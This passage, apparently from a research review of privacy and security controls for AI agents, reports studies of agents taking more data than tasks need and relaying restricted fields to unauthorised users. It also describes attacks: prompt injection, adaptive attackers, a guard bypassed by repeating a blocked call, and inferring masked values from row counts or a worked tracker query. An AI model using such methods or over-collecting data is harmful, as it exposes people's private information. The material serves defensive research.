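The separation works best when the request already contains the plan. If Dana asks her assistant to do whatever Marta's latest ticket requires, the planning model can't know the steps without reading the ticket. Such requests are also easier to attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a system that generates new attacks. On its banking tasks, an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the attacker in 66.7% of cases when the user's request was least specified and 13.9% when it was fully specified.

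### Newer models and old attacks

Some current models resist AgentDojo's original attacks without a defence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two undefended models on 20 banking cases each, and no attack succeeded against either. Adding a strict list of permitted payments therefore could not lower the attack success rate, and it cut task completion without attacks from 100% to 80% by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. In *AutoDojo*, a filter called PIGuard reduced the success rate of the original attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but task completion fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

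A company choosing a defence should therefore test how many tasks the defence causes the model it uses to fail. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. A model whose rate is already near zero couldn't improve that much, but it might still lose tasks.

### Turning written rules into policy code

Many companies already have written rules for their staff, and a language model can translate these into code that a policy engine enforces. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried this with 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Gemini 3 Pro wrote policies in the policy language Cedar, and Cedar's tools checked them for errors and contradictions. Another model judged whether the policies matched the written rules. An earlier team had coded 23 of the rules by hand.

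The paper says that its policies cover more than those 23 but gives no total. The published files list 16 of what they say are 56 numbered clauses in the document (29%), which is hard to reconcile with the paper's count. Four of the document's eight sections have no code because they concern matters such as tone, clinical reasoning and how to refuse misuse, and Cedar can block a tool call but can't judge what the agent writes.

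Only two of the privacy section's seven rules became code. One limits the purpose of a request, and the other limits how many results a query may return. The files leave out the rules against repeating direct identifiers, pasting full records and helping to identify patients. Dana's company would have the same difficulty with "don't mention the customer's identity number", but could avoid it by removing the field at the gateway.

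To test enforcement, the researchers replayed recorded runs through the policies. Cedar blocked all 99 adversarial runs that tried to change a record, but it also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that did so. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing. A live agent might have gone back and asked the user, which a recorded run can't do. The study measured coverage rather than completed work, so a policy that banned every change would have scored at least as well.

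*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) measured completed work as well as prevented violations, using simulated airline customers and a GPT-5.4 agent. Without a guard, the agent correctly handled 86.5% of the cases that required preventing a forbidden change, and completed 43.3% of the permitted changes. Guards written as code raised the first figure to 96.9% but halved the second to 21.2%. The paper's own system reached 97.9% and 58.7% by telling the agent which required step it had missed. However, the system relies on a language model to judge each step, and an agent can get past it by immediately repeating a blocked call.

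### How people answer approval prompts

MiniScope and Progent both ask a person to decide when the software can't. The study by Wu, Yang and colleagues offers some evidence of how well this works. In a quarter of the study's permission questions, the assistant asked for data it didn't need. Participants shared this data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. 97% of participants shared too much at least once.

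The study's participants had just answered questions about privacy, and every permission question warned that the assistant might collect unnecessary data. Someone interrupted at work would probably be less careful, although participants may have shared more readily because the stakes were imaginary. The study didn't follow anyone long enough to measure fatigue.

Participants were more cautious about data that sounded sensitive, whether or not the task required it. They withheld Social Security numbers in 46% of cases where the assistant needed them, but overshared the name of a workspace in 89% of cases. Dana might therefore protect Marta's identity number but approve a search of every ticket in her region.

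People might pay more attention to confirmation prompts if they saw fewer of them. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how the simulated user behaved. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. Neither figure measures whether a real person would answer correctly.

Consent is therefore a weak safeguard against an agent that asks for too much, particularly if the agent also explains why it needs the data. Dana's company could use trusted software to write the consent prompt and list the fields the task normally uses. It should also protect the identity number with a rule that Dana's approval can't override.

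### Attackers who adapt and permissions in use

The main AgentDojo results come from fixed attacks, but a real attacker can try again. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which show attacks in coding environments succeeding 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If anyone can send Dana's company a ticket, the figure for 100 attempts is the most relevant.

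Newer models are still vulnerable to attack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks written by people now succeed less than 1% of the time against some models, but that groups of cooperating agents still find attacks that work on even the most robust models. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), new attacks on the planning stage of AgentDojo tasks succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 50.7% of runs. Enforcement outside the model cut the combined rate for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku from 47.3% to 2.5%, but it cut the rate for Grok-4 only from 76.8% to 47.3%.

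*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives stronger support for using ordinary code as a defence. It tested nine defences against an attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the filter searched the model's answers for known secrets. Deciding whether Dana's task justifies opening a record is harder, and code can enforce that decision only after somebody has made it.

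The permissions in these tests are also better documented than those in most companies. El Helou and colleagues used tools with written descriptions, and MiniScope relied on public documentation that lists what each scope allows. Dana's support system may have undocumented scopes with names like `legacy_full`, created by someone who has since left. Both studies used requests written by language models, partly because real ones are private and hard to obtain. A company could run a matcher alongside its existing controls for a few weeks, without letting it block anything, and compare the calls it would have refused with the calls that employees' tasks needed.

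## Experiments on withholding fields

An agent that opens only the record it needs may still receive fields it doesn't need. Millstone and colleagues tested whether OBPE, the proxy that filtered Dana's customer search, could withhold those fields without making the agent useless.

### How the trial worked

The researchers set 71 tasks in their imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, filled with invented records. The tasks belonged to 35 clusters, each built around one scenario. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. Every task ran three times under each of 17 combinations of model and safeguards, for a total of 3,621 trials. Each trial began with a fresh copy of the records, so one agent's changes couldn't affect the next trial.

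In the simplest arrangement, the agent's prompt described only its role and its tools. A second arrangement added six data-handling rules to the prompt. A third kept those rules and placed OBPE between the agent and the business systems.

The main measure of safety was the "trace failure", which the researchers could identify from each trial's logs without using a model as a judge. A trial counted as a trace failure if protected data entered the model's input, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or the agent completed a change that the policy forbade.

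The main measure of useful work was "safe-useful completion". A trial counted only if it finished without a trace failure, the agent tried the expected tool, and a language model judged that the agent had done the permitted work without revealing a protected fact in paraphrase.

| Outcome, all four models | No rules | Prompt rules | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
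| Protected data entered the model's input | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe-useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

With the prompt rules, far fewer answers contained a protected value, but protected data still entered the model's input in more than half of the trials. Lee and Lee saw the same pattern when they relied on a prompt alone to make their agents anonymise data.

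The zero for the model's input is largely due to OBPE's design, since a field that the proxy removes can't reach the model. The researchers still had to find out whether the released software removed everything the policies covered and whether agents could work with what was left. The figures for forbidden changes and safe-useful completion are therefore more informative than the fall in trace failures.

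### Why the paired estimate is smaller

In the raw data, trace failures fell by 57.4 percentage points when the researchers added OBPE to the prompt rules. Their main estimate of the reduction is 41.2 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). The raw figure weights all trials equally, while the main estimate compares matched tasks and weights all clusters equally.

Suppose one cluster has 12 tasks and OBPE prevents a failure in all of them, while another has a single task in which nothing fails with or without OBPE. The reduction in failures is 92 percentage points when averaged over the 13 tasks, but 50 points when averaged over the two clusters, because it is 100 points in the first and zero in the second.

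The trial's 35 clusters were about this uneven, with 23 containing one task and the largest containing 12. Since the raw gap exceeds the paired estimate, OBPE must have made more difference in the larger clusters. Weighting clusters equally is better here because 12 versions of one scenario, each run three times, aren't 36 independent pieces of evidence.

Within the trial, the evidence consistently favored OBPE. Of the 34 clusters in this comparison, 23 had fewer failures with OBPE, 11 had the same number and none had more. Across the whole trial, 39 runs didn't finish, mostly because of a fault in the software that ran the simulated attacker. Even if every missing outcome in the main comparison had been unfavorable to OBPE, the estimate would still favor it by 33.8 points.

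Safe-useful completion rose by 21.8 points in the paired analysis, with an interval from 9.5 to 35.2. This figure is less certain because it depends on the judgments of Claude Opus 4.8. With GPT-5 as the judge, the gain was 19.1 points. The two models agreed on 87.2% of decisions about whether an agent had fulfilled its task, and no person checked either model's decisions.

### Adding the controls one at a time

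The researchers added OBPE's controls in steps, using only Claude Sonnet 4.6, to see what each one contributed. They started with controls on whole records, which can refuse a call, narrow a query or discard records from the response.

| Controls in place | No trace failure | Task fulfilled | Safe-useful completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on whole records | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Also removing fields | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
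| Also masking fields and guarding updates | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Also masking patterns in text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

With only the prompt rules, Sonnet had avoided a trace failure in 38.1% of trials, so controls on whole records helped little. Those controls can keep the assistant out of record 4413 but can't hide a single field of record 4412. Removing fields took protected notes out of records the agent was allowed to open. The third step hid email addresses in a staff directory and stopped agents from changing certain fields. The researchers added both controls at once, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. Pattern masking then hid passwords and similar secrets in the remaining text.

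Each step also prevented more failures in the paired analysis, by 9.9, 7.8 and 11.5 points. Dana's company therefore has a reason to go beyond the `national_id` field, because a good share of the leaks came through ordinary text. But the 100% in the last row applies to secrets planted in this set of tasks, and other tests of free text produced much worse results.

OBPE also worked without help from the prompt. In Sonnet trials without the six rules, it cut trace failures from 59.5% to 1.0%.

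### Checking the answer, and attackers who adapt

Some companies use a second model to check what an agent writes. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each of Sonnet's messages and could pass or replace it, trace failures still occurred in 58.6% of trials, compared with none under OBPE. Safe-useful completion was 19.7%, compared with 63.0% under OBPE. The reviewer also required 930 extra model calls and sometimes replaced a useful answer with a refusal.

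The comparison is somewhat unfair to the reviewer, because data entering the model's input counts as a trace failure, and the reviewer starts work only after that. A company that trusts its model provider and worries only about what users read would care less about this measure. Dana's company wants to keep the number from the provider, and a reviewer acts too late to prevent that disclosure.

Twenty of the 71 tasks involved an attacker, played by Claude Opus 4.7, that could revise its request after each reply for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with only the prompt rules (74.9%), and in 2 of 227 with OBPE added (0.9%). Those two were the only trace failures in all the trials that used both. The attacker didn't know how OBPE worked, and it didn't send malformed requests to the proxy, which a determined human attacker might do.

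### What the protection cost

The share of tasks the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9% when the researchers added OBPE to the prompt rules. Part of this drop was unavoidable because the policies blocked ten tasks and held two for a person's approval, but the judge still scored those tasks on whether the agent carried out the requested operation. With those 12 tasks bound to fail, the highest possible score with OBPE was 83%.

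Refusals don't explain all the failures. Agents' fulfilment rate was 90.0% on the five tasks where OBPE changed nothing, but 71.7% on the 54 where it changed the request or the response. In the Sonnet trials, fulfilment also fell by five points when the researchers started removing fields. An agent may fail because it needs a value that the policy hides, or because it doesn't realise that its view is incomplete.

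Safe-useful completion could rise while fulfilment fell because many of the tasks that agents completed without OBPE involved a leak or a forbidden change. The researchers picked tasks in which a policy should act, plus five ordinary ones, which are too few to show how often OBPE would obstruct routine work. Dana's company would have to run its own everyday requests through the proxy to find out.

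### How far the figures carry

All the authors work for Redpanda Data, which has a production version of OBPE, so they had an interest in the outcome. They fixed the tasks, policies and scoring before the trial and released the transcripts, which lets others check the analysis. They also wrote the imitation systems, the policies and the descriptions of each system's fields. In a real company, the people writing those descriptions might overlook a field, and a trial with accurate descriptions can't measure that.

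The fault in the simulated backend's search filters affected 116 trials in the main comparison. Excluding them changes the estimated reduction only from 41.2 to 40.5 points.

Newer models have replaced all four. A newer model might obey the six rules more reliably when it writes an answer, but a tool that returns a whole record still puts the whole record into the model's input. The exposure figures should therefore stay accurate longer than the answer figures. A more capable model might also be better at inferring what OBPE has removed.

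### Addresses rebuilt from names

In four of the 1,065 trials with all of OBPE's controls, the final answer contained an exact email address that had never entered the model's input. The agents had combined a visible name with the usual format of addresses at that domain, in some cases while explaining why they wouldn't disclose the address. Two of these four trials were the attacker's successes.

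OBPE had worked as designed. If Dana's assistant sees that one of Marta's colleagues is `joao.reis@example.com`, it can guess `marta.silva@example.com` even if the proxy masks that field completely. Hiding a value is useful only if the agent can't predict it from the data it still sees. An agent can often predict a work email address, but rarely a national identity number.

Background information makes prediction easier. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) describes a method by Charpentier and Lison that searches a collection of documents for relevant passages, then has a language model use them to fill in masked details. An agent with a search tool already has what it needs to do this. The rate of four in 1,065 is therefore weak evidence about an agent that has more documents to search and a reason to look.

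### Finding a hidden value by counting rows

In a separate trial, an agent searched the hidden email field and looked at how many rows matched.

| Text the agent searched for in the hidden field | Matching rows |
|---|---|
| `@partner` | 2 |
| `yara` | 1 |
| `singh` | 1 |

OBPE had masked the addresses in the response, but the backend still used the real ones for the search. The logs recorded no trace failure, because no exact address reached the model or the answer. One judge decided that the agent had revealed a protected fact, while the other decided it had revealed only that protected data existed. The 0.2% failure rate doesn't include such leaks.

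Database researchers worked on the same problem in the 1970s while trying to publish totals and averages without exposing individuals. Denning and Denning's *Data Security* distinguishes access controls from inference controls, which stop people from deducing confidential data by combining the answers to several queries. Removing a field is access control, but preventing deductions from the row counts requires inference control.

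An obvious inference control is to refuse any statistic that covers only a few records. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that people can almost always get around it. Its example is a table of 12 university employees that gives no statistics about groups of fewer than two or more than ten. The questioner knows that Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and wants her salary. The women's salaries total $90,000, and those of the women who are not computer science professors total $75,000. Both groups are within the size limits, so the questioner can get both totals and subtract to find Dodd's salary, $15,000.

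Counts of a hidden field work in the same way. Suppose Dana's assistant can count customers in her region but the system refuses any count below 100. The region has 600 customers on the Business plan, and only one is called Marta Silva. An agent that wants the first digit of her identity number can ask two questions:

1. How many Business customers are *not* called Marta Silva? The answer is 599.
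2. How many Business customers are not called Marta Silva *or* have an identity number starting with 4? The answer is 600.

The second group contains the same 599 people, plus Marta if her number starts with 4. The count went up by one, so it does. If *A* stands for being on the Business plan, *B* for being called Marta Silva and *x* for having a number that starts with 4, then

$$\text{count}(A \wedge B \wedge x) = \text{count}\big(A \wedge (\neg B \vee x)\big) - \text{count}(A \wedge \neg B).$$

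The system would refuse the count on the left, which covers at most one person, but it answers both counts on the right. The group of 599 is called a tracker. By asking more questions of the same form, the agent could find the remaining digits, even though every answer covers about 600 people.

This tracker works only for Marta. Denning and colleagues also describe a general tracker, a single group that lets someone calculate the refused statistics for anyone in the database. If a database of *n* records refuses questions about groups smaller than *k* or larger than *n* − *k*, any group of 2*k* to *n* − 2*k* records can be a general tracker. In Dana's region, with *n* = 12,000 and *k* = 100, the 600 Business customers qualify. Raising *k* far enough rules out such groups, but the database then also refuses many legitimate questions, and other kinds of tracker may still work.

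### Defences against counting

Millstone and colleagues suggest less precise counts and page markers, minimum group sizes, and a query budget that takes earlier queries into account, but they tested none of these defences. The work on trackers already shows that minimum group sizes won't be enough on their own, at least when an agent can combine conditions with "or" and "not".

Rounding counts to the nearest ten would hide the difference between 599 and 600, because both would become 600. But an agent could add or exclude other customers until the two counts fell on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, such as 594 and 595.

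Random noise avoids that problem, but somebody who asks often enough can average the noise away. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) compares adding fresh noise to every answer with adding noise to a private value once and reusing the noisy value. With fresh noise, an attacker's estimate was off by an average of 16.5% after one query, and the protection weakened with every further query. With reused noise, the error stayed at 22.4% however often the attacker asked.

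Denning proposed calculating each answer from a random sample of the matching records, so that the person asking can't control exactly which records are used. The answers are accurate for large groups and poor for small ones. That suits someone who wants an average response time, but Dana wouldn't want an approximate count of open tickets. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, Denning and Schlorer judge such methods by their security, the information they lose and the resources they require. They observe that greater security usually means losing more information and using more resources.

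A query budget is a form of what Denning and Schlorer call audit-based control, in which the system uses a record of earlier queries to decide whether the next answer would reveal too much. Dana's company would have to keep the budget per person, since an agent could otherwise get a new budget by starting a new session. A system that looks for suspicious sequences also has to cope with harmful series of questions hidden among harmless ones. *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a paper on language models that query databases, lists attacks of this kind.

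The real ServiceNow has had the same weakness. Varonis' *Count(er) Strike* (2025) describes how users could infer the contents of records they weren't allowed to see, because the page still showed how many records matched a search. ServiceNow has since added rules that can forbid searches such as "starts with" and "contains" while permitting exact matches. This stops an agent from working out a value piece by piece, but the agent can still guess `marta.silva@example.com` from Marta Silva's name and confirm it with an exact match.

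Dana's company could refuse any request from the agent to filter by identity number, since the agent has no reason to search by that number when it summarises tickets. Email addresses are harder to protect this way, because people do look customers up by email.

### Personal data in free text

Software has to search the text of Marta's ticket to find the identity number she typed there. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of doing this on 100 invented CVs containing 900 personal details in total.

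The first used only regular expressions (regex), which are text patterns such as "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits". The second used Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal data, which relies on an older, smaller kind of language model to recognise names. The two hybrids used such a model only for names and used patterns for numbers and addresses. All four also removed the name of the CV's owner, which the system already knew.

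| Method | Personal details caught | Median time per CV |
|---|---|---|
| Regex | 88.9% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Hybrid, with Presidio finding names | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| Fast hybrid, without Presidio | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The only details regex missed were the names of referees, such as "Greta Fontaine", which weren't known in advance and have no fixed form. Tickets have the same problem when a customer mentions a colleague or a relative. Speed is hardly a reason to accept these misses, since the fast hybrid takes 13 milliseconds and the call to the language model takes a median of 9,120.

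The perfect scores come from an easy test. The CVs averaged 523 characters, shared one layout and took their referees' names from a set of five. The researchers also gave the name-finding methods a list of words to ignore, because the model had labelled the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. They expect all four methods to miss things in real text.

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, used 1,300 prompts that were also invented but more varied. They counted a sensitive item as leaked if all of it, or at least four consecutive characters of it, remained in the outgoing text.

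| Type of text | Leaked with regex | Leaked with regex and Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with personal details | 81.2% | 15.3% |
| Configuration files with passwords and keys | 52.1% | 31.8% |
| Company code | 90.5% | 58.5% |
| Prose that identifies someone indirectly | 100% | 95.0% |

Several differences help explain why Presidio did so much worse here. These prompts included company names, which it often missed, and the researchers used a smaller model for recognising names. The rules also lacked some local formats. When Agyemang and colleagues added a pattern for employee numbers, leaks of those numbers fell from 79.8% to zero. Dana's company could add patterns for its country's identity numbers, including versions with spaces.

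No pattern would help with the last row, because a phrase such as "the finance director whose wife works for our competitor" can identify someone without naming anyone. In a test of 20 such prompts, a model acting as judge could identify the person or organisation in 95% of them both before and after redaction.

With real documents, a further problem is deciding what to remove. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents marked up by hand. A model's score rises when it covers sensitive text and falls when it removes harmless text, and a perfect score is 1. Large general-purpose models with editing tools did best, averaging 0.71. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model made for the task, scored 0.58.

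People don't do this perfectly either. On the part of the test that 85 volunteers also attempted, their pooled decisions scored 0.77 and the best models 0.81. The volunteers removed 89.4% of the items that the benchmark treats as always sensitive, but only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on the situation. Individual volunteers ranged from removing hardly any of the second kind to removing nearly all of them. A company has to decide how to treat such cases, for example whether the name of a customer's employer may go to the model provider, because a better detector can't settle them.

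Removing more text also leaves less for the agent to use. In *RedacBench* (2026), a method that repeatedly attacked and revised its own redactions removed 80.9% of the sensitive statements but preserved only 37.6% of the other information. A ticket summary based on what remained might not be useful.

### Placeholders an agent can work with

An agent has to act on redacted text as well as read it. Each time Dana's assistant calls the model, the host sends a transcript that includes earlier tool calls and their results. If a result listed an attachment at `/home/dana/tickets/silva_complaint.pdf` and the host replaced the path with `[PATH]`, the model would have no usable name for the file in a later call to open it.

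*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) tries to hide private values while keeping the parts that an agent needs. The software might turn a file path into `[ROOT_1]/tickets/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`, which still shows the folder and the file type. It replaces a password or key with an invented one in the same format, so that a command containing it still looks valid. When the model requests a tool call, the software restores the real values locally, on the user's machine.

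They compared this with two simpler methods on 200 invented tasks. One replaced private values with general labels, and the other used labelled placeholders that the software could convert back to the original values.

| Model | Tasks completed with the original text | With SlotGuard | With labelled placeholders | With general labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 21.5% | 2.5% |
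| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 98.0% | 20.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 93.5% | 31.5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100.0% | 89.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% |

The gap between SlotGuard and the labelled placeholders matters most because both methods can restore the real values. The models did better when a placeholder looked like the thing it replaced. But the tasks depended heavily on file paths and commands, so the gap would probably be smaller for an assistant that summarises tickets, where `EMAIL_1` might work well.

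SlotGuard also removed all 20,814 sensitive characters that the researchers had marked in 9,229 file paths. It let through none of 852 planted passwords and keys, while labelled placeholders let through 23.5%. Those leaks match the 200 cases in which a secret appeared in separate pieces, which SlotGuard handles by tracking related values during a session. Its basic rules took about 14 millionths of a second per turn, and an optional model that looks for sensitive names took about three-quarters of a second.

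The researchers planted the secrets in artificial transcripts and report one that SlotGuard missed, the path to an administrator's private key. They didn't test whether an attacker could work out hidden values from the folder names, file types and formats that SlotGuard deliberately keeps. As with other reversible placeholders, an injected instruction may also cause the software to restore a real value in a message to an attacker.

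## Experiments on what agents request and pass on

A gateway has less to remove when an agent asks only for the fields it needs. Dana's assistant could request just Marta's name, plan and ticket text, or her whole record because that call is easier to write. When the assistant hands part of the job to another agent, it also has to choose what to pass on and whether to mention that some of it is confidential. It can request too much or mishandle what it passes on even when no one is attacking it.

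### Two laboratory values or the whole record

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) scored ten models on the data they acquired as well as on what they said. The test has 1,182 simulated tasks in areas such as healthcare, finance and customer support. Before running any model, the researchers defined the minimum data each task required, counting an item only if the task couldn't be completed correctly without it. An agent failed a case if a tool returned sensitive data outside that minimum, whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

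In 218 of the tasks, the agent chooses which fields to request. One asks for a patient's fasting glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and the same tool accepts either of these calls:

```python
query_database(query_type="patient_record", fields="glucose, hba1c")
query_database(query_type="patient_record", fields="*")
```

The first call returns the two values, and the second returns the whole record, including the patient's national identity number and home address. The agent can also list the field names without their contents, so it can find out what to ask for without opening the record. In the published example, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the second call. Its answer gave only the laboratory values, but it disclosed the identity number when the researchers asked a follow-up question.

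Zhang and colleagues report an overall failure rate that covers seven kinds of excess, including opening unrelated files and loading records from the wrong dates. They don't report a separate rate for choosing fields. The last column below is calculated from their breakdown of outcomes.

| Model | Tasks completed | Cases with data outside the task's scope | Share of those cases where the answer didn't reveal it |
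|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.8% | 27.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 91% |

A company that checked only the answers would have missed most of these cases. Models that completed more tasks also tended to take more data they didn't need. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and took unneeded data less than half as often.

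The researchers then told five of the models to protect personal identifiers and health, financial and behavioural records. The rate fell from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1. For all five models, the rate stayed above half its original level.

The definition of "necessary" is strict, and information that would only help an agent confirm its answer counts as excess. A careful employee might well check a second source before reporting a test result, so some of the failures would seem reasonable to the person who asked. Others would not, such as fetching a home address to report a glucose level.

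The follow-up questions are a less reliable measure. On average, in 13% of cases, a model disclosed the protected fact when asked even though the researchers had found no sign that the model had acquired it. The model may have inferred the fact or guessed from the wording of the question.

### A specialist that doesn't know who is asking

An agent with limited access can also get data through another agent with broader access. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this in simulated companies. An employee asks an assistant a legitimate planning question that doesn't request private data. The assistant can search only the public staff directory, so it passes the question to a specialist agent in human resources, finance or security. The specialist can read the full record, and the assistant relays its reply to the employee.

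The researchers chose conditions that made disclosure likely:

- The request to the specialist carried neither the employee's identity nor their permissions.
- The specialist's instructions presented the assistant as a trusted colleague and favoured complete answers.
- The specialist's tool returned every field of the record.
- The restricted fields were relevant to the question.

Ten models each took the test nine times. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs (77.8%), ranging from one run in nine with Llama 3.3 70B to all nine with four other models. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the newest, disclosed it in six.

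The results for human resources show that the models didn't treat all restricted fields alike:

| Field | Runs in which it reached the employee |
|---|---|
| Compensation | 0 of 30 |
| Performance rating | 21 of 30 |
| Improvement plan or watch status | 21 of 30 |

The models may have recognised pay as confidential or thought it irrelevant to a planning question. Either way, they chose information by its subject, without knowing what this employee was allowed to see. People in the permission study by Wu, Yang and colleagues also tended to guard data that sounded sensitive and share the rest.

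The specialist disclosed restricted fields in 73 runs, and the assistant passed them on in 70 of them. All three exceptions came from one model in one department.

The specialist had a tool, `ask_delegating_agent`, that would have returned the employee's identity and permitted fields from the authenticated session. It did not use the tool to ask about either in any of the 90 runs. However, the tool's description said only that it sent a question to the delegating agent, so the specialist had no particular reason to expect a trustworthy answer about permissions.

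Ma and colleagues then changed the system to send the employee's authenticated permissions with the request. In 20 new runs with one model, no restricted field reached the employee. This result is still compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 15%, so the test can't show that the repair always works. All 20 runs also produced a response to the task, but the check was weak because it only required the answer to contain at least one relevant keyword.

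The specialist in the experiment was a confused deputy, although no one was trying to trick it. The repair amounts to delegation. In Dana's company, a billing agent working for `ticket-assistant` would call the billing system with a token whose subject is Dana.

### Summaries that keep the fact and lose the restriction

Permissions attached to a request can't control information that an agent already has and describes in its own words. Suppose Marta writes that her exports failed while she was in hospital and asks the support team not to tell her colleagues why she was away. Dana's assistant summarises the ticket for an agent that drafts a notice to Marta's company. If the summary mentions the hospital but omits her request for privacy, the second agent can't tell that the information was restricted.

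*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 36 invented scenarios from areas such as scheduling, human resources and customer support. Each scenario contains facts the next agent needs, a sensitive fact it doesn't need, and restrictions such as "do not include this in the final report". A model compared each summary with the original and scored every item 1 if it was preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if left out.

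| Model | Restrictions, ordinary handoffs | Restrictions, 25-word limit | Needed facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

Under the 25-word limit, the summaries omitted between 25% and 39% of the restrictions entirely, but none of the facts needed for the task. Statements about where information came from, such as "Alex told me this privately", scored lowest, at 0.29 for GPT-5-mini and 0.08 for DeepSeek. The restriction in Zhou and Zhang's "send this to Alice" example disappeared in a similar way.

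The original texts averaged 29 words, so these results are weak evidence of how well restrictions survive in summaries of long conversations. Wang and colleagues also applied the method to 493 traces of agents' tool calls from PrivacyLens, a dataset by other researchers. Restrictions scored 0.47 in ordinary summaries and 0.28 in short ones, while the needed facts scored 0.95 or above. Restrictions are therefore also lost outside the 36 scenarios, though the PrivacyLens traces are partly artificial too.

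### How the wording of a restriction matters

To find out whether losing a restriction causes a leak, Wang and colleagues gave the next agent the same sensitive fact with five different levels of warning. This table counts how many of 48 outputs disclosed the fact, including in paraphrase:

| Warning | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 47 | 48 |
| "Use discretion" | 44 | 36 | 31 |
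| "Please consider not disclosing" | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| The fact "is confidential" | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| "Do not disclose" the fact | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A vague request for discretion had little effect. Even a polite suggestion worked much better, presumably because it told the agent what to do. When a warning was missing, agents seldom added one themselves. Only three of 40 summaries the researchers examined added any restriction on the sensitive fact.

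Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that confidentiality labels worsen leakage. But they compared 44 cases with labels against 1,138 different cases, and they acknowledge in their appendix that such a comparison can't show what the labels caused. The matched test is better evidence that a clear restriction affects what an agent writes, though it doesn't show that a label would stop an agent from opening a record.

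Restrictions are harder to preserve across a longer chain of agents. When each of three agents could recall only part of the previous handoff, the restriction score fell by a further 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek between the first handoff and the third. Leaks sometimes became less common at the same time because later agents had also lost the secret, so a company that measured only leaks might think its restrictions were working.

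### Removing the phrase but not the meaning

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the leaks. When they relied on instructions and templates for the summaries, 58 of 288 outputs from GPT-5-mini and 42 of 288 from DeepSeek contained a forbidden phrase. They then had software delete each scenario's forbidden phrases from the summary before the next agent received it, and none of the 288 outputs from each model contained one.

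As with OBPE's zero for protected data entering the model's input, the method itself explains much of this result, because the test looked for the same phrases that the software had deleted. Three further checks looked for the meaning instead:

| Check | Outputs that still disclosed something |
|---|---|
| Researchers' review of the riskiest outputs | 5 of 40 (GPT-5-mini), 14 of 48 (DeepSeek) |
| Automatic judge, all outputs | 31 of 288 (GPT-5-mini), 39 of 288 (DeepSeek) |
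| Two outside reviewers, both agreeing | 10 of 130 (both models together) |

One output didn't mention that someone had lost their job but included a warning against sharing "employment status or related details". Another omitted a medical condition but described the request as health-related and mentioned correspondence with a provider. Whether these count as leaks is partly a matter of judgment, and the two outside reviewers disagreed about 27 of the outputs. Wang and colleagues trust the human reviews more than the automatic judge, which tended to flag any mention of a sensitive category.

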